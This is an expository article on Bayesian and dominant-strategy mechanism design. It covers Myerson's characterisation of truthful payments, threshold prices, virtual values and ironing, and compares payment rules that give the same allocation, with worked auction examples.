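# Threshold pricing and monotone allocation rules: when a Bayesian mechanism can be made truthful ex post

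## Mechanisms, truthful reporting and willing participation

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory concerned with writing rules for people who know things that the rule-writer does not. A seller with one painting does not know what each bidder would pay for it, and farmers who might share a drainage system do not know what it is worth to their neighbours. If people are asked for these values and their answers also determine what they pay, everyone has a reason to name a low figure. The designer therefore chooses the rules, and above all the payments, so that it is in each person's interest to answer honestly.

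Threshold pricing is one way to make truthful reporting optimal. Suppose raising a report never lowers an agent's chance of winning, whatever the others report. If the designer then charges each winner the lowest report that would still have won, nobody gains by lying, even after seeing all the other reports. Many mechanisms in the literature meet the condition only on average over what the others might report, and it is not obvious how threshold pricing would work for them.

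The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a known rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. He added incentives in a second paper, in 1972, where he asked when it would be in participants' own interest to send true messages.

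### The model

The simplest case has one item and $n$ agents who might receive it. Each agent $i$ has a type $v_i$, a number that only agent $i$ knows. Under private values, the type is what the item is worth to that agent in money, and nothing the other agents know would change it. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, illustrated the distinction between private values and other cases with a painting. A bidder may not know how much a rival enjoys looking at it, or whether the rival has found out that it is a copy. Private values cover only the first situation, because in the second the bidder would revise his own valuation on learning the rival's.

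Money enters utility linearly. An agent who wins with probability $q_i$ and pays $t_i$ has utility

$$v_i\,q_i - t_i .$$

An agent with a value of 8, a one-in-four chance of winning and a payment of 1.5 has utility $2-1.5=0.5$. Agents are risk-neutral under this formula, so a one-in-four chance at an item worth 8 is as good to them as 2 in cash. An agent who stays out gets no item and pays nothing, so its utility is zero.

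In a direct mechanism each agent reports a type, which may be false. For every profile of reports $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, the allocation rule gives agent $i$'s probability of winning, $q_i(r)$, and the payment rule gives the amount $t_i(r)$ that agent $i$ owes. The profile of true types is $v$, and $v_{-i}$ lists the true types of everyone except agent $i$, so $(r_i,v_{-i})$ is the profile in which agent $i$ reports $r_i$ and all the others report the truth.

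Real auctions are rarely direct mechanisms, but the revelation principle lets a designer study only those. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium with the same outcomes. In that direct mechanism, the designer collects the reported types and plays each agent's equilibrium strategy for it, so an agent who gained by lying to the designer could have gained in the original game by, in Myerson's phrase, "lying to himself".

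*Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2020), a set of Brown University lecture notes, gives the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best to bid half their value, so bidders with values 10 and 6 bid 5 and 3, and the winner pays 6. In the direct version, the bidders report 10 and 6, the designer halves both numbers and runs the same auction, and the winner again pays 6. This direct version is the ordinary second-price auction, with truthful bids. The revelation principle guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out other, worse equilibria in the same mechanism.

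### Interim and ex post

Whether an agent can gain by misreporting its type depends on what it knows. At the interim stage, it knows its own type and only the probabilities of the others' types. Ex post, it knows everyone's type. A small example illustrates the difference. Two bidders each have a value of 4 (low) or 8 (high), with equal odds and independently of each other. The allocation rule comes from *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, by Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues; the values 4 and 8 are only illustrative. If the two reports match, each bidder wins with probability 1/2. If they differ, each bidder wins with probability 1/4, and the seller keeps the item with probability 1/2.

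| A bidder's chance of winning | Rival reports low | Rival reports high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder reports low | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Bidder reports high | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The last column is the interim view and the four cells are the ex-post view. Ex post, the bidder knows both reports but does not yet know who has won, because the mechanism's lottery has not been drawn.

Let the seller charge each bidder a flat fee of 1.5 for taking part, win or lose.

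### Three standards of truthfulness

A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if truth-telling is each agent's best report on average over the others' types, provided that the others are truthful:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i\,q_i(v_i,v_{-i})-t_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[v_i\,q_i(r_i,v_{-i})-t_i(r_i,v_{-i})\big]\quad\text{for every } v_i,\,r_i .$$

The left side is agent $i$'s expected utility from reporting its true type $v_i$, and the right side is its expected utility from reporting some other $r_i$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over $v_{-i}$, using the probabilities that agent $i$ assigns to the others' types. The flat-fee mechanism satisfies this condition because a bidder's average chance is 3/8 and its fee is 1.5 whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying.

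Now suppose a high bidder finds out that the rival is low. Reporting truthfully gives the bidder $8\cdot\tfrac14-1.5=0.5$, while pretending to be low gives $8\cdot\tfrac12-1.5=2.5$, so the bidder would lie.

The other two standards exclude this. To see how they differ, let the item's worth to agent $i$ depend for a moment on everybody's type, and write it $w_i(v)$. A mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible (EPIC) if truth-telling is each agent's best report for every profile of the others' types, provided that the others are truthful:

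$$w_i(v)\,q_i(v_i,v_{-i})-t_i(v_i,v_{-i})\;\ge\;w_i(v)\,q_i(r_i,v_{-i})-t_i(r_i,v_{-i})\quad\text{for every } v,\,r_i .$$

It is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC, or DIC in some papers) if truth-telling is best whatever the others report, true or false:

$$w_i(v)\,q_i(v_i,r_{-i})-t_i(v_i,r_{-i})\;\ge\;w_i(v)\,q_i(r_i,r_{-i})-t_i(r_i,r_{-i})\quad\text{for every } v,\,r_i,\,r_{-i}.$$

In the EPIC inequality, $v_{-i}$ is what the other agents report, and it also helps determine what the item is worth to agent $i$. In the DSIC inequality, their reports $r_{-i}$ can differ from their true types $v_{-i}$.

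Under private values, $w_i(v)$ is just $v_i$, so the others' types enter the EPIC inequality only as reports. Every possible report is also a possible type, so an inequality that holds for every $v_{-i}$ also holds for every $r_{-i}$, which is DSIC. Conversely, DSIC implies EPIC because it covers truthful reports, so the two standards are equivalent under private values. The Brown notes assert this equivalence for every direct mechanism, but the argument needs private values. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) gives a public-goods example in which each agent's benefit depends partly on the others' types, and the payments make truth-telling EPIC but not dominant.

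Hurwicz defined incentive compatibility in terms of dominant strategies. Researchers moved away from this definition after some discouraging results, the best known being Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's proof that in quite general settings the only dominant-strategy mechanism is a dictatorship. Dominant-strategy mechanisms are much easier to design when utility is linear in money, but by then researchers normally studied Bayesian mechanisms.

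The main reason to return to DSIC is that a BIC mechanism depends on what agents believe about one another. Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, point out that an auctioneer may have decent evidence on bidders' values from past sales but hardly any on their beliefs, which nobody observes. A DSIC mechanism needs no evidence about beliefs, and no agent regrets a truthful report after seeing the other reports. However, the stronger requirement generally limits what a designer can achieve.

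### Taking part

Truthfulness is of little use if agents would rather stay away. Individual rationality (IR) means that a truthful agent does at least as well as by staying out, which is to say at least zero. As with truthfulness, it matters when one checks. Interim IR requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i\,q_i(v_i,v_{-i})-t_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every } v_i ,$$

and ex-post IR requires

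$$v_i\,q_i(v)-t_i(v)\ge 0\quad\text{for every profile } v .$$

With the flat fee, the mechanism satisfies interim IR but not ex post IR. On average a low bidder gets $4\cdot\tfrac38-1.5=0$ and a high bidder gets $8\cdot\tfrac38-1.5=1.5$, so both are willing to participate. But a low bidder who meets a high rival has only a 1/4 chance of winning, worth 1, and still owes 1.5, so that bidder is 0.5 worse off than if they had not participated.

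Ex-post IR alone does not protect a bidder from the lottery, because the inequality can hold even if the bidder pays without winning. A designer can fix this by charging winners $t_i/q_i$ and losers nothing, which leaves the expected payment unchanged. Ex-post IR then ensures that the price never exceeds the winner's value.

Recent papers tend to pair dominant-strategy truthfulness with ex post participation, and Bayesian truthfulness with interim participation. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, for instance, require a nonnegative payoff at every profile from their dominant-strategy mechanisms but only a nonnegative average payoff from their Bayesian ones. Brooks and Du (2021) explain in *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design* that the participation condition has to hold at every profile if bidders are to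 be willing to take part whatever they believe about one another. They also warn that a seller's profit problem looks very different under interim participation. The pairing is a choice, because truthfulness and participation are separate conditions. A mechanism can be DSIC and still leave some truthful agents worse off than if they had stayed out.

### Monotone pointwise and monotone on average

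What goes wrong in the table is that a higher report sometimes hurts. An allocation rule is pointwise monotone if, for every fixed profile of the others' reports, an agent's chance of winning never falls as its own report rises:

$$q_i(v_i',v_{-i})\ge q_i(v_i,v_{-i})\quad\text{whenever } v_i'>v_i,\ \text{for every } v_{-i}.$$

An allocation rule is monotone on average if the average chance $Q_i(v_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[q_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big]$ never falls as $v_i$ rises. With independent types, pointwise monotonicity implies monotonicity on average, since an average of chances that never fall cannot fall either. The converse fails. In the table, the average chance in the last column stays at 3/8, so the rule is monotone on average, but the chance in the first column drops from 1/2 to 1/4, so the rule is not pointwise monotone.

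No payments can make this rule DSIC. Suppose the rival reports low and the seller charges more for a low report than for a high one. Reporting low raises the chance of winning by 1/4, which is worth 2 to a high bidder and 1 to a low bidder. The surcharge must therefore be at least 2 to stop the high bidder from reporting low, but at most 1 to stop the low bidder from reporting high, which is impossible. Myerson's theorem states the general link between monotone rules and truthful payments.

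### When truthful on average can become truthful always

Since payments cannot fix the rule, the designer has to change it. Suppose each bidder gets a 3/8 chance in all four cells and the fee stays at 1.5. Every bidder has the same average chance as before, the seller still collects 3 in total, and the item still sells with probability 3/4. But reports no longer affect anything, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy, and a low bidder's payoff is now zero against either type of rival, instead of 0.5 or −0.5. Gershkov and colleagues get the same numbers by choosing, among all symmetric rules with these averages, the one with the smallest sum of squared chances.

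The question of when a mechanism that is truthful on average can be made truthful for every type profile has a strict and a looser version. The strict version keeps the allocation rule and changes only the payments. The looser version also allows a new allocation rule, as long as the things people care about stay the same on average. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer 2026) uses the looser version, requiring that every type of every agent keep its interim expected utility and that expected total surplus not change. Both versions leave open whether agents who were willing to take part on average are still willing once they know everyone's type, and who bears the cost if the designer requires that they be.

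## The sale of one item: Myerson's theorem and the threshold price

The two-bidder lottery with values 4 and 8 had no truthful payments because a higher report could lower a bidder's chance of winning. More generally, Myerson's theorem states that, under private values, payments can make an allocation rule DSIC exactly when the rule is pointwise monotone. The rule then determines those payments almost completely.

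### What truthfulness forces

Fix one agent and the reports of everyone else. The agent's chance of winning and its payment now depend only on its own report, so write them as $q(v)$ and $t(v)$, and write $u(v)=v\,q(v)-t(v)$ for the utility of a truthful agent of type $v$. Take two possible types, $a<b$. Neither may gain by posing as the other:

$$b\,q(b)-t(b)\ge b\,q(a)-t(a),\qquad a\,q(a)-t(a)\ge a\,q(b)-t(b).$$

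Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves $(b-a)\,(q(b)-q(a))\ge 0$, so $q(b)\ge q(a)$ when $b>a$. A DSIC mechanism must therefore have a pointwise monotone allocation rule, whatever its payments are. *Myerson's Lemma* (Goldner, 2023) gives an example of a rule that is not monotone, which awards the item to the second-highest bidder. Against rivals who bid 10 and 2, a bid of 6 wins but a bid of 11 loses.

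The same inequalities also pin down the payments. A type $b$ that reports $a$ gets what a truthful $a$ gets, plus an extra $b-a$ whenever it wins, which comes to $u(a)+(b-a)\,q(a)$. Truthfulness requires $u(b)$ to be at least that much. The mirror-image argument for type $a$ bounds the difference from above, so

$$(b-a)\,q(a)\;\le\;u(b)-u(a)\;\le\;(b-a)\,q(b).$$

For types that are far apart, this leaves a lot of room. Suppose types run from 0 to 1 and the chance of winning equals the report, $q(v)=v$. Applied once to types 0 and 1, the bounds are 0 and 1. Now cut the range into ten equal steps, apply the inequality to each step and add up. The bounds become 0.45 and 0.55, and with a hundred steps they are 0.495 and 0.505. They close in on 1/2, the area under $q$. The same happens for any monotone rule, because with steps of width $\delta$ the two bounds differ by only $\delta\,(q(b)-q(a))$.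 If $\underline v$ is the lowest possible type, then

$$u(v)=u(\underline v)+\int_{\underline v}^{v}q(z)\,dz .$$

Since $t(v)=v\,q(v)-u(v)$, the payment formula follows:

$$t(v)=v\,q(v)-\int_{\underline v}^{v}q(z)\,dz-u(\underline v).$$

The integral is the agent's information rent, the gain that the mechanism must leave the agent so that it reveals its type. The last term is the utility of the lowest type. It can vary with the other agents' reports but not with the agent's own, so the designer can add a fee or a gift based on the others' reports without changing anyone's incentives. Because $u$ never falls as $v$ rises, every type is willing to take part ex post as long as the lowest type is. A seller who wants to maximize revenue sets $u(\underline v)=0$.

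### Why monotonicity is enough

So far the argument runs from truthfulness to monotonicity and the formula. For the other direction, take any monotone $q$ and charge the payments in the formula. An agent of type $v$ that reports $r$ gets $u(r)+(v-r)\,q(r)$. The truth therefore beats the lie by

$$u(v)-u(r)-(v-r)\,q(r)=\int_r^v \big(q(z)-q(r)\big)\,dz .$$

If the agent underreports, $q(z)\ge q(r)$ for every $z$ between $r$ and $v$, so the integral cannot be negative. If it overreports, $q(z)\le q(r)$ on that range, but the integral's lower limit is now above its upper limit, so it still cannot be negative. The agent therefore gains nothing from either lie. In the example with $q(v)=v$, an agent of type 0.8 gets a utility of 0.32 from reporting truthfully and 0.275 from reporting 0.5.

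### The threshold price

Under a deterministic rule, $q$ is either 0 or 1, and if the rule is monotone it switches from 0 to 1 once, at the agent's threshold $c$. The area under $q$ up to a winning type $v$ is then $v-c$. With $u(\underline v)=0$ the winner pays

$$t(v)=v-(v-c)=c ,$$

and a loser pays nothing. The 6 that the winner pays in a second-price auction with bids of 10 and 6 is its threshold.

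Nisan (2007), in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, derives the same price without an integral. All winning reports must have the same price, or winners would switch to the one with the lowest price. If that price were above the threshold, a bidder whose value lay between the two would win at a loss and would rather lose. If it were below, a bidder whose value lay between the two would lose an item that it would profit from buying at that price. The University of Edinburgh's *Single-Parameter Domains* applies the result to the first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The allocation rule is monotone, so the auction fails to be truthful only because the winner does not pay its threshold.

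This argument, like the small steps above, needs types in between. Suppose values are whole numbers, the rival bids 6 and the rival wins ties. A bid of 7 wins and a bid of 6 loses, so any price from 6 to 7 makes truthful bidding optimal. The threshold, defined as the lowest winning report, is 7, the highest of these prices. Nisan notes that, in general, payments are unique only when the possible types form a connected set. When there are gaps between types, as with the values 4 and 8, the designer has some choice of price.

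### Several levels, several thresholds

Some allocation rules assign quantities other than 0 and 1. For example, a search engine sells two advertising slots, and an advertiser values each click on its advertisement at $v$. The top slot gets one click per search and the lower slot gets half a click on average. Three advertisers bid 10, 6 and 2 per click, and the slots go to the highest bidders in order. The same payment formula applies, with $q$ as the average number of clicks per search.

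From the highest bidder's side, the rivals' bids are 6 and 2. It gets no clicks with a bid below 2, half a click with a bid between 2 and 6, and a full click above 6. The formula gives

$$t(10)=10\cdot 1-\big(4\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot 1\big)=4 .$$

The first bidder's payment of 4 is also the sum of each threshold times the clicks gained there, $2\cdot\tfrac12+6\cdot\tfrac12=4$. The second bidder gets half a click once its bid passes 2 and would have to bid more than 10 to get the other half, so it pays $2\cdot\tfrac12=1$. The third bidder pays nothing. Brown University's *Sponsored Search* (2025) derives the general version, in which the payment is the sum, over all jumps in the click rate below the agent's bid, of the size of the jump times the bid at which it occurs.

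Charging each advertiser, for every click, the lowest bid that would have kept its own slot is simpler, but it can give an advertiser a reason to bid below its value. The top bidder would pay 6 and the second would still pay 1. An advertiser with a value of 9 facing rivals at 6 and 2 would then make $9-6=3$ in the top slot, but $4.5-1=3.5$ by bidding 5 and taking the lower one. With the threshold sum, that advertiser pays 4 for the top slot, makes 5 and has no reason to move down. Search engines have nevertheless used the simpler price, under the name generalised second-price auction, and Roughgarden (2016) notes in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* that it is not truthful.

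When several identical units are for sale and each buyer wants one, each buyer's allocation again jumps only once as their bid rises. Every winner's threshold is then the highest losing bid.

### A gap in the uniqueness proofs

The payment formula is correct, but several well-known proofs that no other payments would work are incomplete. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, examined them. The usual proof writes the two incentive inequalities as bounds on the payment difference,

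$$a\,\big(q(b)-q(a)\big)\le t(b)-t(a)\le b\,\big(q(b)-q(a)\big),$$

divides by $b-a$ and lets $b$ approach $a$. This gives $t'(v)=v\,q'(v)$, and integration by parts then produces the formula. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, derived it this way in 2001 for agents who bear a cost per unit of work. They assumed twice-differentiable functions and wrote that essentially the same reasoning covered the rest. Nisan, in his treatment of rules with lotteries, argued that a monotone function has a derivative almost everywhere and that this is enough.

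Integrating $z\,q'(z)$ gives the wrong price for a threshold rule. Suppose an agent loses below 1/2 and wins above it. The derivative $q'$ is zero everywhere except at 1/2, where it does not exist, so $\int z\,q'(z)\,dz=0$. The correct price is 1/2, all of which comes from the jump that the derivative misses. Assuming that $q$ is continuous does not fix the problem. Apt and Heering's counterexample is the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has derivative zero wherever the derivative exists. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) still uses the same invalid step, integrating a derivative that exists only almost everywhere, although it reaches the right formula.

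To repair the proof, Apt and Heering take two truthful payment rules for the same allocation rule and look at their difference $G$. The bounds above force

$$|G(x+h)-G(x)|\le |h|\cdot|q(x+h)-q(x)| ,$$

so $G$ is continuous, and its derivative is zero wherever $q$ is continuous. If $q$ has finitely many jumps in any bounded range, as with a single item or advertising slots, $G$ is constant between jumps and cannot change at them, so it is constant throughout. A monotone function can also jump at every rational number, and for such cases they rely on a theorem about real functions by Goldowski and Tonelli. They accept two textbook proofs, by Krishna and by Börgers, but point out that both depend on Lebesgue's theory of integration.

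The mistake does not put any auction in doubt. Nisan's direct argument already covers win-or-lose rules, and the small-step argument used above, which is Myerson's own from 1981, uses no derivatives, only the fact that a monotone function has a well-defined area under it. The lecture notes *Preliminary notes on auction design* make the same point geometrically. They treat $q(a)$ as the slope of a straight line that touches the utility curve at $a$ and never rises above it, and such a line exists even where $q$ jumps.

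### What Myerson proved in 1981

The proof also works with the average chance $Q(v)$ in place of $q(v)$, the average payment $T(v)$ in place of $t(v)$, and $U(v)=v\,Q(v)-T(v)$. When types are independent, an agent that misreports its value faces the same distribution of rivals as an agent who truly has the reported value, so the two inequalities and the rest of the proof still hold.

| | For every profile of the others' reports | On average over the others' types |
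|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | DSIC | BIC |
| Condition on the rule | $q$ never falls as the agent's report rises | $Q$ never falls as the agent's report rises |
| Utility | $u(v)=u(\underline v)+\int q$ | $U(v)=U(\underline v)+\int Q$ |
| Payment | $t(v)=v\,q(v)-\int q-u(\underline v)$ | $T(v)=v\,Q(v)-\int Q-U(\underline v)$ |
| Willingness to take part | ex-post IR if $u(\underline v)\ge0$ at every profile | interim IR if $U(\underline v)\ge0$ |

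Myerson's 1981 lemma is the Bayesian result in the right-hand column. Lecture notes and slides routinely credit him with the ex post result in the left-hand column, and Apt and Heering trace the name "Myerson's Lemma" to a 2004 book by the economist Paul Milgrom. The credit is understandable, because the same argument proves both results and the payments Myerson chose for his optimal auction follow the left-hand formula at every profile. But his lemma's conditions are weaker. They fix only an agent's average payment, which the designer can spread over the rivals' reports in many ways. They also allow rules that are monotone only on average and so have no threshold prices.

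### Virtual values

Many rules are monotone, and a seller who wants revenue has to pick one. Suppose the seller knows the distribution of each agent's type, where $F(v)$ is the probability that the type is at most $v$ and $f(v)$ is the density. Types are independent, and the lowest type gets zero utility. Hold the others' reports fixed. By the payment formula, the agent's expected payment is

$$\int \Big(v\,q(v)-\int_{\underline v}^{v}q(z)\,dz\Big)f(v)\,dv .$$

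In the second part, the chance $q(z)$ counts once for every type above $z$, and those types have total probability $1-F(z)$. Exchanging the order of integration therefore turns that part into $\int q(z)\,(1-F(z))\,dz$. Collecting terms gives

$$\int q(v)\left(v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}\right)f(v)\,dv=\mathbb E\big[q(v)\,\varphi(v)\big],\qquad \varphi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)} .$$

The University of Edinburgh's *Optimal Auctions* (2026) gives the full calculation. The function $\varphi$ is the agent's virtual value, and an agent's expected payment equals its expected virtual value, counted as zero when it loses.

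The virtual value $\varphi(v)$ subtracts a term from the buyer's value because lowering the price to sell to more types also reduces what higher types pay. Suppose a single buyer's value is uniform on $[0,1]$, so that $\varphi(v)=2v-1$. If the seller cuts its price from 0.6 to 0.5, it gains 0.05 by selling to a further tenth of types at 0.5 each, and loses 0.04 because the 40% of types who would have bought at 0.6 each pay 0.1 less. Revenue rises from 0.24 to 0.25. A further cut to 0.4 gains 0.04 and loses 0.05, so revenue falls. In *Optimal Mechanisms*, Hartline (2013) describes this as charging the low types for the revenue that serving them loses on the high types. The highest type has nobody above it, so its virtual value equals its value.

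Added up over all agents, expected revenue is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i q_i(v)\,\varphi_i(v_i)\Big]$$

minus whatever utility the lowest types get. The payments have dropped out. Two mechanisms that allocate the item in the same way and leave the lowest types equally well off earn the same on average, which is Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem. The calculation works just as well with $Q$ and $T$ in place of $q$ and $t$, so it covers every BIC mechanism.

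If incentives are ignored, the best rule gives the item at each profile to the agent with the highest virtual value, and the seller keeps it if all the virtual values are negative. A seller who values the item keeps it unless some virtual value exceeds the seller's own value. Myerson calls the problem regular when every $\varphi_i$ is strictly increasing. In that case, a higher report raises the agent's own virtual value and leaves the others unchanged, so a winning agent that raises its report still wins. The rule is therefore pointwise monotone, and threshold prices make it DSIC.

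Myerson was looking for the BIC mechanism with the highest revenue and required only that the rule be monotone on average. The optimal rule turned out to be pointwise monotone because the problem splits into a separate choice at each profile, and an agent's priority in that choice depends only on its own type. With independent private values and one item, the auction that earns the most among DSIC mechanisms therefore also earns the most in the much larger class of BIC mechanisms, as the computer scientist Shah notes in his lecture slides.

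### Two bidders uniform on [0,1]

With two bidders whose values are uniform on $[0,1]$, a bidder with value $v$ has virtual value $2v-1$. The higher bidder has the higher virtual value, which is nonnegative when the bid is at least 1/2. The revenue-maximizing auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. A winner's threshold is the larger of 1/2 and the rival's bid.

Hartline computes the expected revenue with a reserve of $\tfrac12$ case by case. With probability $\tfrac14$ both values are below $\tfrac12$ and the seller earns nothing. With probability $\tfrac12$ exactly one value is above $\tfrac12$, and the winner pays $\tfrac12$. With probability $\tfrac14$ both are above $\tfrac12$, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages $\tfrac23$. The expected revenue is therefore $\tfrac14+\tfrac16=\tfrac5{12}$. Without a reserve, it is the average of the lower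 value, $\tfrac13$. In *Optimal Auctions*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that the expected revenue for a general reserve $R$ is $(1+3R^2-4R^3)/3$, which is highest at $R=\tfrac12$.

The bidders' joint expected gain falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The seller receives half of what they lose. Nobody receives the other half, because a quarter of the time the seller keeps an item that both bidders want.

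The optimal reserve is the point where $\varphi$ crosses zero, which does not depend on the number of bidders. The reserve matters less as the number of bidders grows, because somebody else usually bids above it. Roughgarden also recounts Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer's theorem that, with regular, identically distributed bidders, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least as much with one extra bidder as the best auction earns without that bidder. With uniform bidders, for example, the second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/2 with three bidders, more than the 5/12 the best auction earns with two.

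Reserve prices also seem to raise revenue in practice. In a 2008 field experiment that Roughgarden describes, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for about half a million search terms on Yahoo. Yahoo's reserve was 10 cents for every term, while the theoretical optimum for many terms was 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo moved its reserves to the average of the old and optimal values, and its auction revenue rose by several percent. Yahoo's auction was not truthful, so the experiment tested the advice about reserves, not threshold pricing itself.

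### One bidder uniform on [0,1], the other on [0,2]

When bidders differ, the best auction no longer sells to the highest bidder. Let $v_1$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and $v_2$ uniform on $[0,2]$. The virtual values are $2v_1-1$ and $2v_2-2$. Bidder 1 wins when its virtual value is nonnegative and above bidder 2's, and the same goes for bidder 2, so the thresholds are

$$c_1=\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;v_2-\tfrac12\big),\qquad c_2=\max\!\big(1,\;v_1+\tfrac12\big).$$

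Bidder 2 must outbid bidder 1 by 0.5 to win. With values of 0.8 and 1.2, the virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so bidder 1 wins and pays 0.7, although the item is worth more to bidder 2. With values of 0.8 and 1.4, bidder 2 wins and pays 1.3. This handicap keeps a bidder with a high value from bidding as if its value were moderate. In a plain second-price auction, bidder 2 never pays more than 1, because bidder 1 never bids more than 1.

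Working out the expected revenue of four auctions, all of them DSIC, shows where the money comes from:

| Auction | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Second price, no reserve | 20/48 ≈ 0.417 |
| Second price, reserve of 1/2 for both | 25/48 ≈ 0.521 |
| Second price among bidders who meet their own reserve (1/2 for bidder 1, 1 for bidder 2) | 30/48 = 0.625 |
| Highest virtual value wins | 31/48 ≈ 0.646 |

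Nearly all of the gain comes from the two reserves, and the handicap adds only 1/48. This fits a more general result, which Shah attributes to Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden, that second-price auctions with bidder-specific reserves earn at least half of the optimal revenue. Their result is for regular bidders with identical distributions, but according to the University of Edinburgh, this bound also holds when the distributions differ.

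The second row also gives the outcome when the seller wrongly believes that both values are uniform on $[0,1]$. The seller earns 25/48 instead of 31/48, but neither bidder has any reason to lie or to stay away. Myerson pointed out that this holds for the optimal auction in general, because the densities do not appear in the payment formula. Errors in them reduce the seller's revenue without affecting truthfulness or participation.

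### Ironing

If a virtual value falls over some range of types, giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value is no longer monotone. Hartline's example is a bidder whose value is uniform on $[0,3]$ with probability 3/4 and uniform on $(3,8]$ with probability 1/4. Its virtual value is $2v-4$ up to 3 and $2v-8$ above 3, so it rises to 2, drops to −2 and then rises to 8. The drop occurs because the density is much lower just above 3, so lowering the price slightly there gains few buyers and loses revenue on many higher types. With two such bidders, a bidder at 2.9 would beat a rival at 2.5 but lose to the same rival if it reported 3.5, so no payments could make the rule truthful.

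Myerson's remedy, now called ironing, replaces $\varphi$ with the closest nondecreasing function. The construction starts with a curve that plots the running total of virtual value, added up from the lowest type, against the share of types counted so far. This curve is concave where $\varphi$ falls. The ironed virtual value is the slope of the highest convex curve that lies on or below it. Wherever the convex curve lies strictly below the original, it is a straight line, so all types in that range get the same priority.

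In the example, the straight stretch covers types from about 2.38 to 4.38, which all have an ironed virtual value of about 0.76, the average of $\varphi$ over that range. Ironing leaves $\varphi$ unchanged for all other types, and the reserve is 2, where $\varphi$ first reaches zero.

No rule that is monotone on average earns more than the rule that awards the item to the highest ironed virtual value. If a rule is monotone on average, its revenue computed with ironed virtual values is at least its true revenue, and the two are equal if the rule treats all types within each ironed range alike. Awarding the item to the highest ironed virtual value treats these types alike and maximises the computed revenue at every profile, so it also maximises true revenue. Since ironed virtual values never fall as the type rises, the best BIC auction is pointwise monotone even without regularity.

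Bidders whose types have equal priority tie, and Myerson's version breaks the tie with a fair lottery. Against a rival of type 3, a bidder loses if its type is below 2.38, wins with probability 1/2 if it is between 2.38 and 4.38, and always wins if it is higher. Payments follow the same threshold sum as for the advertising slots, so a bidder of type 6 pays $\tfrac12\cdot2.38+\tfrac12\cdot4.38=3.38$. A bidder of type 4 pays 1.19 on average, which the seller can collect by charging 2.38 if the bidder wins and nothing if it loses. The seller could also settle every tie in favour of one named bidder. The rule would then be deterministic and earn the same expected revenue. Against a rival of type 3, the threshold would be 2.38 for the favoured bidder and 4.38 for the other.

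## Four ways to charge for the same item: who may end up worse off

Since BIC determines only average payments, the same allocation rule can have very different payment rules. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform on $[0,1]$, and the item goes to the one with the higher value, with no reserve. A bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$. If the lowest type gets nothing, the payment formula gives an average payment of $v^2-\tfrac12v^2=\tfrac12v^2$ and an average gain of $\tfrac12v^2$. The four payment rules below all have these averages, and the seller's expected revenue is $\tfrac13$ under each.

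### Four payment rules

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their own bid. An exercise in the University of Edinburgh's *AGTA Tutorial 8* (2026) is to show that bidding $v^2/2$ is an equilibrium. A bidder of value $v$ who bids as if the value were $r$ wins with probability $r$ and has an expected payoff of $vr-r^2/2$, which is highest at $r=v$. The direct version, which charges each bidder half the square of their report, is therefore BIC.

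In an all-pay auction, a bidder with value 0.8 who faces a rival with value 0.9 pays 0.32 and gets nothing. The loser always pays something, and the average loss is 1/12. The auction is also not EPIC. If the bidder had known its rival's value, it would have reported slightly more than 0.9, won, paid about 0.405 and gained about 0.395. With $n$ bidders the equilibrium bid is $\tfrac{n-1}{n}v^n$ and expected revenue is $\tfrac{n-1}{n+1}$. A first-price auction has the same expected revenue, but in the all-pay auction $n-1$ bidders pay and get nothing.

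In the first-price auction, where only the winner pays its bid, each of the two bidders bids half its value. The direct version charges the winner half its report. Nobody is worse off, because a truthful winner keeps half its value and a loser pays nothing. But a bidder with value 0.8 who learns that the rival's value is 0.3 can gain by lying. A truthful report wins at a price of 0.4 and leaves a gain of 0.4, while a report just above 0.3 wins at about 0.15 and leaves about 0.65. A bidder who would lose can also gain by lying. Against a rival at 0.9, the same bidder could report just over 0.9, pay about 0.45 and gain about 0.35.

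The third rule is the second-price auction with a side payment. Each bidder, win or lose, also pays the rival's report minus 1/2, and receives money if that number is negative. The rival's value averages 1/2, so the side payment averages zero. A bidder's own report doesn't change the side payment, so truth-telling remains optimal whatever the rival reports. On average a bidder still gains $v^2/2$, so the rule is interim IR. But a bidder with value 0.8 who faces a rival at 0.9 loses the item and still pays 0.4. A winner can also end up worse off. Against a rival at 0.7, the same bidder gains 0.1 from the item but makes a side payment of 0.2. Over all pairs of values, a truthful bidder has a negative payoff with probability 7/16.

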